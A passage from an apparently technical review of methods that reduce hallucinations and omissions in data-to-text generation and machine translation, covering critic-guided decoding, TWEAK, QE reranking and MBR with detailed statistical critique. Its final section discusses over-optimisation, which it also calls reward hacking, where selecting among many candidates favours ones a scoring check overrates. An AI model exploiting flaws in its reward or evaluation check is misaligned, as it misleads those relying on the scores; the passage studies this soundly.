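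The accuracy figures also make the critic look better than it is. If the F1 score describes a single class, an accuracy of 92.0% and an F1 of 0.718 imply that this class made up only 10% to 18% of the examples. A critic that always predicted the other class would then have been right 82% to 90% of the time.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a critic has learned its labels, but these labels were a poor guide to faithfulness. Lango and Dušek also conclude that a critic doesn't need training examples from the generator it will guide.

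With beam search, all five critics improved the entailment score. The random-sentence critic raised it from 0.852 to 0.898, while the two critics trained on the generator's output again improved it least, to 0.866 and 0.861. But on OpenDialKG, three critics lowered the entailment score. The random-word critic raised it from 0.748 to 0.796 but lowered BLEU from 11.74 to 9.67.

### What annotators found with the critics

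Five experts in language processing annotated the outputs of all six systems for 100 WebNLG inputs, without knowing which system had produced which output. An output had a major hallucination if it included at least one fact that the data did not support. Minor hallucinations were mostly misspelt names.

Major hallucinations fell from 40% of outputs to 30% with the random-word critic. The fall was larger on longer inputs, at 15.3 percentage points for inputs with three or more facts and 20 points for those with five or more. The 20-point figure rests on very few cases. According to the counts in *Think While You Write* (Qiu, Embar and colleagues, 2023), about a sixth of the inputs in the WebNLG test set have five or more facts, so a random sample of 100 would include about 17 of them, and a 20-point fall would amount to three or four outputs.

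Even the overall fall is uncertain, because detecting a drop from 40% to 30% reliably can take several hundred inputs. A paired test such as McNemar's could help, but Lango and Dušek report only totals. A net gain of 10 is significant at the 5% level only if the two systems' results differed on at most 26 inputs, for example if the critic removed hallucinations from 18 outputs and introduced them into 8. The critic changed about two thirds of all outputs, so the results could well have differed on more than 26. Three critics reached 29% or 30%, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all three were compared with the same baseline, so if it scored badly by chance, every gain would be inflated.

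The critics showed no consistent effect on omissions, which ranged from 20% to 27% with them and were 25% without. Nothing in the method suggests they should have one, because during training an unfinished version of a correct description counts as correct, so a critic doesn't learn to penalise a text for what it hasn't mentioned yet.

To measure agreement, one annotator repeated another's work on 60 outputs from 10 inputs. The two gave the same answer in 86% of cases. Cohen's kappa was fairly good for omissions (0.88) and major hallucinations (0.68), but lower for repetitions (0.48), minor hallucinations (0.19) and disfluent text (0.07). The random-sentence critic appeared to cut disfluent outputs from 20% to 11%, but this is weak evidence because agreement on disfluency was barely above chance.

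A critic may also need to match its generator more closely than these results suggest. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026) tested a word-level detector with three models on test prompts from RAGTruth. The detector significantly reduced automatically flagged errors for only one model, the one whose way of splitting words into tokens was most similar to that of the detector's training data.

### Predicting how many errors a text contains

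A critic gives one probability and can't tell an addition from an omission. Garneau and Lamontagne (2023), in *Guided Beam Search to Improve Generalization in Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation*, trained separate models to predict the number of each. At every step of beam search, they add this to a text's score:

ω × (values in the table − predicted omissions) − γ × predicted additions

The classifier's training examples pair one table with another table's description. Values found only in the first table count as omissions, and values found only in the second count as additions. This pairing produced tens of thousands of examples from about 1,000 French descriptions of criminal court records.

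The benefit was large for criminal provisions that were rare in the training data or missing from it. Three evaluators from a law faculty rated descriptions of 45 such provisions, and the average score rose from 3.9 to 7.4 out of 10 with guidance. Scores rose for 41 provisions and fell for 4. For a charge of influencing a municipal officer, the ordinary system described a drink-driving arrest. The guided system described the right offence but cited the wrong section of the Criminal Code. Part of the improvement may come from a wider search, since the guided system's best configuration kept 15 partial texts and the ordinary system's kept 5.

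On WebNLG, where training data is plentiful, guidance reduced the predicted number of additions per text only from 0.11 to 0.10. The predicted number of omissions was 0.00 with and without guidance.

### Completing the sentence before judging it

Qiu and colleagues avoid relying on unfinished text alone. For each candidate word, their method, TWEAK, has the generator complete the description greedily. A check then scores both the text so far and the completion:

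score = log p(text so far | x) + α × [w × h(x, text so far) + (1 − w) × h(x, completed text)]

Here h measures how well the facts support a text, and α is the weight of the check. The fraction w is the length of the text so far divided by the length of the completed text. It starts near 0 and rises towards 1, so the check relies mainly on the completion while there is little text to judge.

In the entailment version, h is an entailment model's score for whether all the facts together imply the text. Qiu and colleagues also tried scoring only the text so far (w = 1) and only the completion (w = 0).

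#### A worked ranking

One WebNLG input gives Carnival Corporation as the parent company of Costa Crociere. T5-large with ordinary beam search reversed the two and made Costa Crociere the parent. Suppose that the text so far is "Costa Crociere" and the decoder is comparing "is" with "belongs". The probabilities and support scores are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| | "is" | "belongs" |
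|---|---|---|
| Completed text | Costa Crociere is the parent company of Carnival Corporation | Costa Crociere belongs to Carnival Corporation |
| Probability of the word | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Its logarithm | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| Support for the text so far | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Support for the completed text | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| w | 3/9 | 3/6 |
| Combined support | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Score at α = 8 | 1.17 | 2.80 |

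The shared words "Costa Crociere" add the same amount to both scores, so the table leaves them out. At α = 8, the value Qiu and colleagues used for WebNLG, "belongs" scores higher although its probability is ten times lower. With α below about 4.7, "is" would score higher. Checking only the text so far would also favour "is", since "Costa Crociere is" contains no error yet.

If support runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 8 lets a fully supported candidate outrank an unsupported one that is nearly 3,000 times as likely under the generator (e⁸ is about 2,981). With the critic's λ at 0.25, even a hundredfold difference in the critic's probabilities offsets only a threefold difference in the generator's. This difference in weight probably explains much of why TWEAK changes BLEU more than the critics do on WebNLG.

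Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. In a 30-token description, the decoder must generate about 15 extra tokens on average to complete the text for each candidate at each step.

### Training the check on altered facts

The entailment model merges all the facts into one passage, so it can't show which fact a text contradicts. It also tends to give unfinished sentences low scores, even when nothing in them is wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a replacement on a dataset they call FATE, which they built from WebNLG as follows:

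1. An OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, changes one fact in an input. It may alter the subject, the relation or the object.
2. The same model edits the description as little as possible to match the changed fact, and marks the words it edited.
3. The researchers cut both descriptions at a random point, to imitate a text so far and its continuation.
4. Any part that includes marked words counts as unsupported by the original facts. All other parts count as supported.

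For example, the fact that Dublin is Ireland's largest city might be changed to say that Dublin is the national capital. The new statement is true, but the original fact doesn't support it, so the classifier learns to judge faithfulness rather than factuality. The classifier scores each fact separately against both parts of the text and averages the log probabilities.

FATE has 18,102 such pairs, but they cover a narrow range of errors. Each wrong description replaces a fact with a different one, and none adds a detail to an otherwise correct text, such as an invented remark about friendly staff. The Dublin example does resemble an elaboration that Priyanka and colleagues found in model outputs, in which the relation "largest city" became "county seat". Some of the changes are also absurd. One example in the prompt turns an airport's location into its birthday, which is much easier to detect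 than a plausible mistake.

### Gains in FactKB and losses in BLEU

Qiu and colleagues tested TWEAK with BART-large and T5-large on WebNLG and on two other collections of facts and descriptions, TekGen and GenWiki. The trained check had seen only WebNLG. Each cell gives the FactKB score and then BLEU, and the entailment column is for the version that combines the text so far with the completion:

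| Test set | Generator | Beam search | Entailment version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | BART | 28.91 / 54.23 | 30.47 / 51.62 | 31.34 / 53.14 |
| WebNLG | T5 | 31.29 / 58.93 | 32.71 / 51.71 | 33.34 / 57.31 |
| TekGen | BART | 11.57 / 21.34 | 15.20 / 17.57 | 13.24 / 19.26 |
| TekGen | T5 | 11.64 / 21.35 | 15.86 / 10.66 | 13.44 / 21.51 |
| GenWiki | BART | 14.24 / 37.48 | 19.51 / 25.54 | 15.72 / 29.52 |
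| GenWiki | T5 | 14.67 / 37.25 | 29.57 / 11.53 | 17.54 / 30.62 |

On WebNLG, the trained version has the higher FactKB score and loses little BLEU. On unfamiliar data, the entailment version has the higher FactKB score, but its BLEU drops severely.

The paper's headline figures understate the BERTScore loss on TekGen and GenWiki. They give an average gain of 7.17 points in FactKB and a loss of 0.32 points in BERTScore, but these come from different versions of TWEAK. The versions that gained 7.17 points in FactKB lost an average of 2.29 in BERTScore, while those that lost only 0.32 in BERTScore gained about 1.7 in FactKB.

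#### A doubled score on GenWiki

With T5-large on GenWiki, the FactKB score doubled while BLEU fell by more than two thirds. The higher FactKB score alone doesn't establish that the texts became more faithful, because FactKB is a doubtful measure for this task. Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (*FactKB*, 2023) trained the classifier on news summaries that people had labelled as factual or not. Its best version averaged 89.4% accuracy across the two classes on that kind of text. On two sets of health claims, the best figures were 64.8% and 60.1%, where guessing gives about 50%. They did not test it on lists of facts.

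FactKB's scores for WebNLG are also hard to reconcile with human judgement. T5-large gets 31.29 with beam search, yet human annotators found about 87% of outputs from a similarly trained T5-large faithful. The score also rises with the number of facts, although longer inputs generally lead to more errors. TWEAK's trained version with BART scored 18 on inputs with one fact and 43 on inputs with five to seven. FactKB's scores therefore seem to depend partly on something other than faithfulness, perhaps the length of the text or the number of names in it.

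Wording alone can change both scores. For one input, beam search produced a description saying the Aston Martin V8 was "made in the United Kingdom", while the entailment version had the country as "the location of the assembly" of the car. The two descriptions convey essentially the same facts, but the entailment version's clumsier wording had a higher FactKB score and matched the reference less closely.

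Some of the gain on GenWiki may be real. Priyanka and colleagues cite an estimate that descriptions in this dataset leave 58.1% of the facts unused, and that 65.1% of the text can't be guessed from the facts. A generator trained on these descriptions learns to add details that aren't in the facts, so a check has more to remove. A faithful output may also match the reference less well.

But a description that keeps all the facts should still share many names and phrases with the reference. A fall in BLEU from 37.25 to 11.53 seems too large to come from removing additions alone. TWEAK can also lower BLEU without any apparent benefit. On WebNLG, the version that checked only the text T5 had already generated lowered BLEU from 58.93 to 44.96, while FactKB rose by just 0.20. The GenWiki result most likely combines some gain in faithfulness with considerable damage to the text. Human judgements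 of the GenWiki outputs could show how much of each there was, but the human study covered only WebNLG.

#### Check weight and beam size

With BART on WebNLG, raising the weight α increased FactKB scores in almost every setting and lowered BLEU scores. The trained version had a higher BLEU score than the entailment version at every weight, and a higher FactKB score from α = 6 upwards. On TekGen and GenWiki, its BLEU score was again higher at every weight, but its FactKB score was lower. A suitable weight depends on the generator and the data. For GenWiki, Qiu and colleagues used 8 with BART and 2 with T5.

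A larger beam gives the check more partial texts to choose from. When Qiu and colleagues increased the beam size from 2 to 15, the trained version of TWEAK extended its FactKB lead over ordinary beam search, while its BLEU deficit levelled off after a size of 4. TWEAK benefited from more candidates, although the critic hardly benefited from more next words. A likely reason is that TWEAK gives its check much more weight, so it can select a candidate that the generator ranked low.

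### What annotators preferred with TWEAK

For the human study, Qiu and colleagues used T5-large and 127 WebNLG inputs, spread evenly over one to seven facts. Long inputs were therefore much more common than in the full test set. Annotators compared each TWEAK version with beam search and could rate an output better, similar or worse, or say that they couldn't decide. The win rates leave out pairs rated similar:

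| Comparison with beam search | Faithfulness | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment version | 56.06% | 56.67% | 36.07% |
| Trained version | 59.09% | 56.06% | 45.83% |

Both versions won more often than they lost on faithfulness and completeness, and lost more often on readability. But Qiu and colleagues don't report how many pairs were similar, so it is unclear how often TWEAK made a difference. If each input had one judgement and every remaining pair had a winner, a rate of 59.09% would fit all of these outcomes:

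| TWEAK more faithful | Beam search more faithful | Similar | TWEAK wins, share of all 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | 105 | 10% |
| 39 | 27 | 61 | 31% |
| 65 | 45 | 17 | 51% |

In the top row, TWEAK improves the result on a net four inputs out of 127, and in the bottom row on 20.

The advantage in faithfulness is also not statistically clear for either version. Even in the bottom row, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 50% to 68%, and in the middle row it runs from 47% to 71%. The entailment version's 56.06% must be 37 wins out of 66 under the same assumptions, which gives an interval from about 44% to 68%.

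The evidence for a loss in readability is stronger for the entailment version than for the trained version. The entailment version's win rate of 36.07% fits 22 wins out of 61 or 44 out of 122, and either would be significantly below 50%. The trained version's win rate of 45.83% is compatible with no loss, so that version looks like the safer choice on text similar to its training data.

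## Generating many translations and keeping the best-scoring one

TWEAK has to complete a sentence for every candidate word it checks. Most work on translation instead reranks complete translations. If the score doesn't depend on the model's word probabilities, reranking also works with commercial models that return only finished text.

The score usually comes from quality estimation (QE), in which a trained model rates a translation from the source and the translation alone, without a human reference. Best-of-N reranking with QE has three steps:

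1. The translation model samples N translations, y₁ to y_N, of the source x.
2. The QE model takes the source together with each translation and returns a number, QE(x, yᵢ).
3. The program keeps the translation with the highest number.

As a formula,

output = argmax over i of QE(x, yᵢ)

where "argmax" means the candidate that gives the highest value.

Eight translations cost less than eight times as much as one, because the model processes the prompt only once. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

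2 × A × (P + N × T) + 2 × B × N × S

A and B are the parameter counts of the translation model and the QE model. P is the length of the prompt in tokens, T is the average length of a translation, and S is the combined length of the source and one translation. If A is 14 billion, B is half a billion, P is 100, T is 50 and S is 100, going from one translation to eight raises P + N × T from 150 to 500, or 3.3 times. The QE model adds about 6% to the translation model's compute for eight translations.

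### Comparing the candidates with one another

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding doesn't need a QE model. It treats the candidates as stand-ins for human reference translations and keeps the one that agrees best with all of them:

MBR(yᵢ) = [u(yᵢ, y₁) + u(yᵢ, y₂) + … + u(yᵢ, y_N)] / N

output = argmax over i of MBR(yᵢ)

The utility u(y, r) measures how good y would be if r were the reference. It can be BLEU or a trained score such as COMET. The human translation is unknown, but if the model's samples resemble human translations, a candidate close to most of the samples is probably close to a human translation too.

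MBR compares every candidate with every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of candidates. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 512 candidates, for which QE reranking needs 512 scores and MBR needs 262,144. To save time, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses QE to pick a shortlist and MBR to choose from it. With 512 candidates and a shortlist of 32, that would take 512 + 32² = 1,536 scores.

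The two methods can disagree. The German sentence "Der Mann nimmt seit Montag Antibiotika" means that the man has been taking antibiotics since Monday. Suppose the model produces these four translations, with invented scores:

| | Candidate | u with 1 | u with 2 | u with 3 | u with 4 | MBR | QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man has been taking antibiotics since Monday. | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
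| 2 | The man is taking antibiotics. | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 3 | The man takes antibiotics. | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 4 | The man is on antibiotics. | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

QE picks the first candidate, which is faithful. MBR picks the second, because three of the four candidates leave out Monday and so score well against one another. The MBR calculation here doesn't compare candidates with the German sentence, so the source affects the result only through the translations the model produced. COMET makes the check slightly more direct because it also uses the source.

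If one sample in ten is about something else entirely, it will have little in common with the other nine, so MBR is unlikely to select it. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes this argument about hallucinations and reports that MBR reduced hallucinated content. MBR should therefore be good at removing occasional mistakes but poor at removing those a model makes most of the time.

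The choice of utility also strongly affects translation quality. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from an English–German system and had professional translators mark errors in the resulting translations. Beam search had an average error penalty of 2.03 per segment. MBR lowered it to 1.57 with BLEURT as the utility, a score trained on human ratings, but raised it to 2.45 with YiSi, which compares numerical representations of the words.

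With recent models, neither MBR nor QE reranking is clearly better. Chen and colleagues mainly propose a rule for stopping early, but they also ran both methods with all 512 candidates. For Hy-MT2, the strongest of their three translation models, MBR beat QE reranking on all four automatic quality measures. For Qwen3-8B and TranslateGemma, QE reranking scored higher on two measures, MBR scored higher on one, and the two methods were nearly equal on the fourth, which uses a language model to mark errors.

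### What a QE score measures

Researchers usually build a QE model by fine-tuning a multilingual language model on pairs of sources and translations, so that it predicts how people rated each translation. Of the models that *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares, COMET-QE predicts direct assessment scores and OpenKiwi-MQM predicts MQM scores.

A QE model therefore learns to value whatever the raters valued. Direct assessment reflects fluency more than preserved meaning, as Kocmi and colleagues noted. MQM covers both. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) breaks down the penalties for Chinese–English machine translations:

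| Error type | Penalty per segment | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3.218 | 60% |
| Omission | 0.505 | 9% |
| Grammar | 0.442 | 8% |
| Addition | 0.025 | 0.5% |
| All types | 5.327 | 100% |

A QE model could ignore additions altogether and still predict these scores almost perfectly. Grammar counts for nearly as much as omissions.

Even a QE model that predicted MQM without error would sometimes give the less faithful translation a higher score. Suppose one candidate reads well but has a small invented detail, which the annotator marks as a minor error, and another is accurate but has two awkward phrases. The first scores −1 and the second −2, so the program keeps the one with the invented detail. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) avoids this by splitting the MQM categories into accuracy errors, such as additions and omissions, and fluency errors, such as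 grammar and register, and scoring each group separately. A decoder that used only the accuracy score would be closer to a faithfulness check.

QE models are known to be weak at detecting omissions. *M²PO* tested them on HalOmi, a set of translations in which people had labelled hallucinations and omissions. When the test included omissions, the correlation between model scores and human labels fell by 0.116 for KIWI-XXL, a large QE model, and by 0.108 for XCOMET, another widely used model. A fluent translation with a clause missing may therefore still score highly.

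### Scoring words before the translation is finished

Reranking can't fix an error that all the candidates share. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an English paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security", which should become "Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit". All 25 translations from beam search got the name wrong. The model had split its probability between two correct next tokens, "Inn" and "Inner", which left the incorrect "inn" as the most likely single token. A quality estimation (QE) score avoids this problem because it can be high for several continuations, while probabilities have to add up to 1.

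Ordinary QE models are designed to score complete translations, so Koneru and colleagues adapted Tower 7B, a language model specialised in translation, to estimate whether each token is good or bad from the source and the translation so far. They took the training labels from MQM error marks, but labelled only the last token of each marked passage as bad and skipped the others in training, because an earlier token may not yet be an error. For example, if a system writes "I played tennis" for a source that means "I play tennis", the annotator marks "played", although its first token, "pla", could still have become "play".

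At each step, the decoder takes five partial translations and the five most likely next tokens for each. It scores these 25 extensions and keeps the best five:

score = α × average log p(token) + (1 − α) × average log p(token is good)

Suppose "inn", "Inn" and "Inner" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the QE model estimates their chances of being good as 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If α is 0.5 and we look at this token alone, the scores are −1.26, −0.65 and −0.86, so "Inn" comes first.

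The table shows XCOMET-XXL scores on texts from WMT23, where higher is better:

| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with 5 beams | 86.93 | 88.91 |
| Reranking 25 translations with XCOMET-XL | 87.79 | 89.49 |
| Reranking 25 translations with the word-level model | 87.40 | 89.51 |
| Word-level model during decoding | 88.95 | 89.82 |
| The same, then reranking the final 5 with XCOMET-XL | 89.08 | 90.00 |

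For English–German, the same word-level model added 0.47 points when it reranked finished translations and 2.02 when it guided decoding, so most of the gain came from checking during decoding rather than afterward. MetricX, an error score from a different developer, also improved, falling from 2.37 with XCOMET-XL reranking to 2.12 with the word-level check.

The advantage over reranking is much larger for long texts. The English–German sources are whole paragraphs, and when Koneru and colleagues split them into sentences, the advantage shrank from 1.16 points to 0.38. A paragraph gives the model many more chances to make mistakes, and 25 complete translations cover only a few of the possible combinations of choices.

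Reranking might have done better with more varied candidates than beam search provides. The word-level check roughly doubles decoding time and needs memory for a second model. Koneru and colleagues did not have people judge the translations, and their labels don't distinguish grammar mistakes from invented facts. The method probably has little effect on omissions, because they leave no words to label.

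### Up to 1,024 candidates with Qwen2.5

Tan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the limits of reranking. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. None had extra training for translation. Each model sampled 1,024 translations for every source in the WMT24 test set, and the researchers drew smaller sets from these to compare results with 1, 2, 4 and more candidates. The QE model was KIWI22, which has about half a billion parameters.

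On the six language pairs with plentiful training data, scores from trained metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while scores based on shared words rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Translations into Icelandic, which has much less data, went badly wrong. To reduce the risk of rewarding a metric's biases, Tan and colleagues selected translations with KIWI22 and evaluated them only with other metrics.

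They also hired four bilingual annotators to rate 50 English–Japanese segments for each model and setting, using the ESA method. These are the mean ratings out of 100:

| Model | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The human reference translations averaged 73.49. Reranking helped every model, but the gain was smaller for the stronger ones. A weak model produces many poor translations, so one picked at random is often bad, and even a rough check can find a better one. The 72B model's first attempt is already within about four points of the reference.

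These ratings measure overall quality, not faithfulness alone, and Tan and colleagues did not report how many additions or omissions the annotators found. They suggest that the translations conveyed more of the source's meaning but shared fewer words with the reference, which would explain why the word-overlap scores didn't keep rising. That is plausible, but better style could have produced the same pattern.

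The sample is also small, at fifty segments, and Tan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the gain had a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 10.7 for the 72B model and from about 11 to 22 for the 3B model. The evidence of a benefit is therefore strong for small models but weaker for the largest.

The table only partly supports Tan and colleagues' claim that small models with 1,024 candidates beat larger ones with a single translation by a wide margin. The 14B model with reranking scored 0.42 points more than the 72B model without it, which is no real difference. The 3B model with reranking beat the 7B and 14B models without it but fell about 5 points short of the 32B one.

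Reranking is most useful in practice when memory is limited. On English–Chinese, the 14B model with eight candidates scored 79.1 on XCOMET, compared with 77.3 for the 72B model with one. The 14B model also needed slightly less computation and about a quarter of the memory. In general, though, a larger model gave better translations than a small model with very many candidates for the same amount of computation.

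### Ranking translations by strong systems

The shrinking gains raise the question of whether QE can still distinguish good translations from slightly better ones. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, using about 200 texts each for English–Chinese and English–Russian from WMT25. For each text, they randomly chose eight translations from up to 18 systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and compared each QE model's ranking with the ranking by human ESA scores.

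They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with the human ranking. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the share in the opposite order. The best QE model reached 0.052 for Chinese and 0.086 for Russian, which means it ordered about 53% and 54% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The QE models picked the best of the eight translations in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

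Wu and colleagues got better results with a language model that compared translations in pairs. They gave it the source and two candidates, and asked which was more accurate and more natural. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, because the order often affects a model's choice. The candidate with the most wins minus losses ranked first. This takes 56 calls for eight candidates. Like MBR, the method compares candidates with one another, but it also includes the source in every comparison.

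With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, Kendall's tau was 0.224 for Chinese and 0.306 for Russian. The judge picked the best translation in 20% of cases for Chinese and 36% for Russian, which is well above chance but far from reliable. Older judges often produced ties, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in more than half of the comparisons.

Eight translations from different systems vary in different ways than eight samples from one model, so this is only indirect evidence about best-of-N reranking. Still, it suggests that the QE models used in most published results add little when all the candidates are good. The judge's instructions also combine accuracy with naturalness, so its verdicts, like QE scores, don't separate the two.

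### Counting hallucinations and omissions

A few studies have counted specific errors instead of measuring overall quality. The oldest of these studies used models that are now far out of date. In the English–German experiment by Freitag and colleagues, MBR reduced major omissions from 18 to 7 and major mistranslations from 70 to 58. The fall in omissions is encouraging, but it is based on only 25 omissions across both sets of translations.

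Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, worked with a small German–English system and deliberately chose 200 sentences that it had often translated badly. For each sentence, they generated ten new translations by switching off random parts of the network, and let a check pick one. Three annotators then labelled the results without knowing which method had produced them:

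| Translation | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 20% |
| Selected by COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| Selected by the source's influence on the output | 22% | 49% |
| Selected by LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close the source and translation are. Its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, not to predict human ratings. Choosing translations by LaBSE score left significantly fewer hallucinations than choosing them by COMET-QE score. Dale and colleagues found that COMET-QE scores barely separated hallucinations from milder errors, which is consistent with its training on ratings of mostly decent translations. They grouped omissions with other errors, so the study doesn't show whether reranking reduced omissions.

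Part of the improvement would have happened without any check. If we select sentences because their first translation was bad, a second attempt will usually be better. The human evaluation did not include a new translation picked at random, which would have shown how much the checks added.

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 2,994 translations as hallucinations, an average rate of 0.127%. For each flagged translation, the researchers sampled 40 new ones and kept the one that LaBSE rated closest to the source. The detector flagged only 38 of the 2,994 replacements.

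They compared several ways of choosing the replacement on a separate set of flagged sentences:

| Replacement | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| Reranking with LaBSE | 99.6% |
| Reranking with COMET | 98.3% |
| MBR, depending on the utility | 97.1% to 98.2% |
| One translation by an older system, NLLB | 96.5% |

Replacing ALMA's hallucinated translations with NLLB's removed nearly as many hallucinations as the best reranking method, even though NLLB hallucinated about 14 times as often overall. The two systems seldom failed on the same sentence. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from detecting a hallucination and trying again, while choosing among 40 candidates adds a few points.

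Between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations, depending on the language, were crude errors in which the translation got stuck repeating a phrase. The results therefore provide little evidence about invented details in otherwise good sentences. The detector compares the meanings of the source and the translation, much as LaBSE does, which may partly explain LaBSE's lead over COMET. However, native speakers confirmed that 97% of the flagged translations they checked in Chinese and 87% in German were seriously wrong.

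For more recent models, the closest evidence to such counts is a human comparison of accuracy. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B produce two sets of 30 translations per source. The model wrote one set independently, and for the other it repeatedly received its earlier attempts with a request for a better version. A QE model, CometKiwi-XL, chose the best translation from each set, and annotators for five target languages compared the chosen translations separately for accuracy, fluency and style.

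The translation chosen from the successive rewrites beat the model's first attempt on accuracy, fluency and style. It was also more fluent and better in style than the one chosen from independent samples, but less accurate. The researchers suggest that the source loses influence as the model keeps revising its own text. These results imply that best-of-N reranking with independent samples probably improves accuracy over the first attempt too, although the annotators did not compare those two directly. Accuracy here covers mistranslations as well as additions and omissions, so the improvement could come mostly from better word choices.

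## When a higher check score stops meaning a more faithful text

A candidate can get the highest check score because it is the best one or because the check overrates it. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of finding a better text, but also of finding one that the check overrates. Whether the chosen text keeps improving depends on how well the score tracks quality, and especially on how large the score's worst errors are.

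### What an imperfect score can gain

Suppose the candidates for one source differ in quality, and that quality and score follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, then

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise is a random number that averages 0 and is unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score favours neither high nor low noise, so the winner's noise still averages 0. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this to prove that

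expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

A table from the University of Washington gives the expected highest score for eight candidates as 1.42. The formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Candidates | Expected highest score | Expected quality, ρ = 0.3 | Expected quality, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
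| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

A score with a correlation of 0.3 needs about 1,000 candidates to achieve what a score with a correlation of 0.7 achieves with 8. It would need more than half a million to match a perfectly correlated score that has 8 candidates.

The winner's score is also further above average than its quality. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality, the winner's score is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.97 above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

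These gains are measured in standard deviations of quality among candidates for the same source. On a 100-point scale, a gain of 1.00 would equal 15 points for a weak model whose translations have a standard deviation of 15, but only 3 points for a strong model whose translations have a standard deviation of 3. This may partly explain why reranking helped the small Qwen models more than the large ones.

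The correlation also has to hold among candidates for the same source. Over a whole test set, a score can correlate well with human ratings because both are lower for difficult sentences. Wu and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.052 to 0.086 for the best QE models. For normal distributions, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.13 (ρ = sin(π × tau / 2)), and the expected gain from eight candidates would be only 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations. For the Gemini 3.5 Flash judge, the same calculation gives 0.49 to 0.66. Noise in the human ratings lowers all these figures, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher.

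The formula is only a rough guide outside the normal model. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's programming tests with 4,096 candidates, a check with a correlation of about 0.50 obtained only 32% of a perfect check's true reward. With 32 candidates, language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 obtained 74%. The correlation is measured over all candidates, but reranking depends only on how the check orders the few at the top.

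### How rare errors can erase the gain

If the noise in the check scores is normally distributed, adding candidates never lowers the average quality of the one chosen. Suppose instead that check score and quality have a correlation of 0.7 for ordinary candidates, but one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the check score it above every ordinary one, although its quality is three standard deviations below average.

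| Candidates | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Expected quality without the flaw | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | −1.06 |

For 100 candidates, the last figure is 0.905 × 1.755 + 0.095 × (−3) ≈ 1.30. Expected quality peaks at about 60 candidates. With 1,000, the chosen text is on average worse than one picked at random, even though its check score is higher than with fewer candidates. Testing the check beforehand on 200 hand-rated candidates would probably miss the problem, because there is an 82% chance that none of them has the flaw.

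Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, because much of the work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the effect changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made it possible to predict how high the true score would get before it fell.

More recent theory explains which errors are dangerous. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, treat the score as quality plus an error, and work out what happens as N grows:

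| Errors in the score | Quality of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Levels off |
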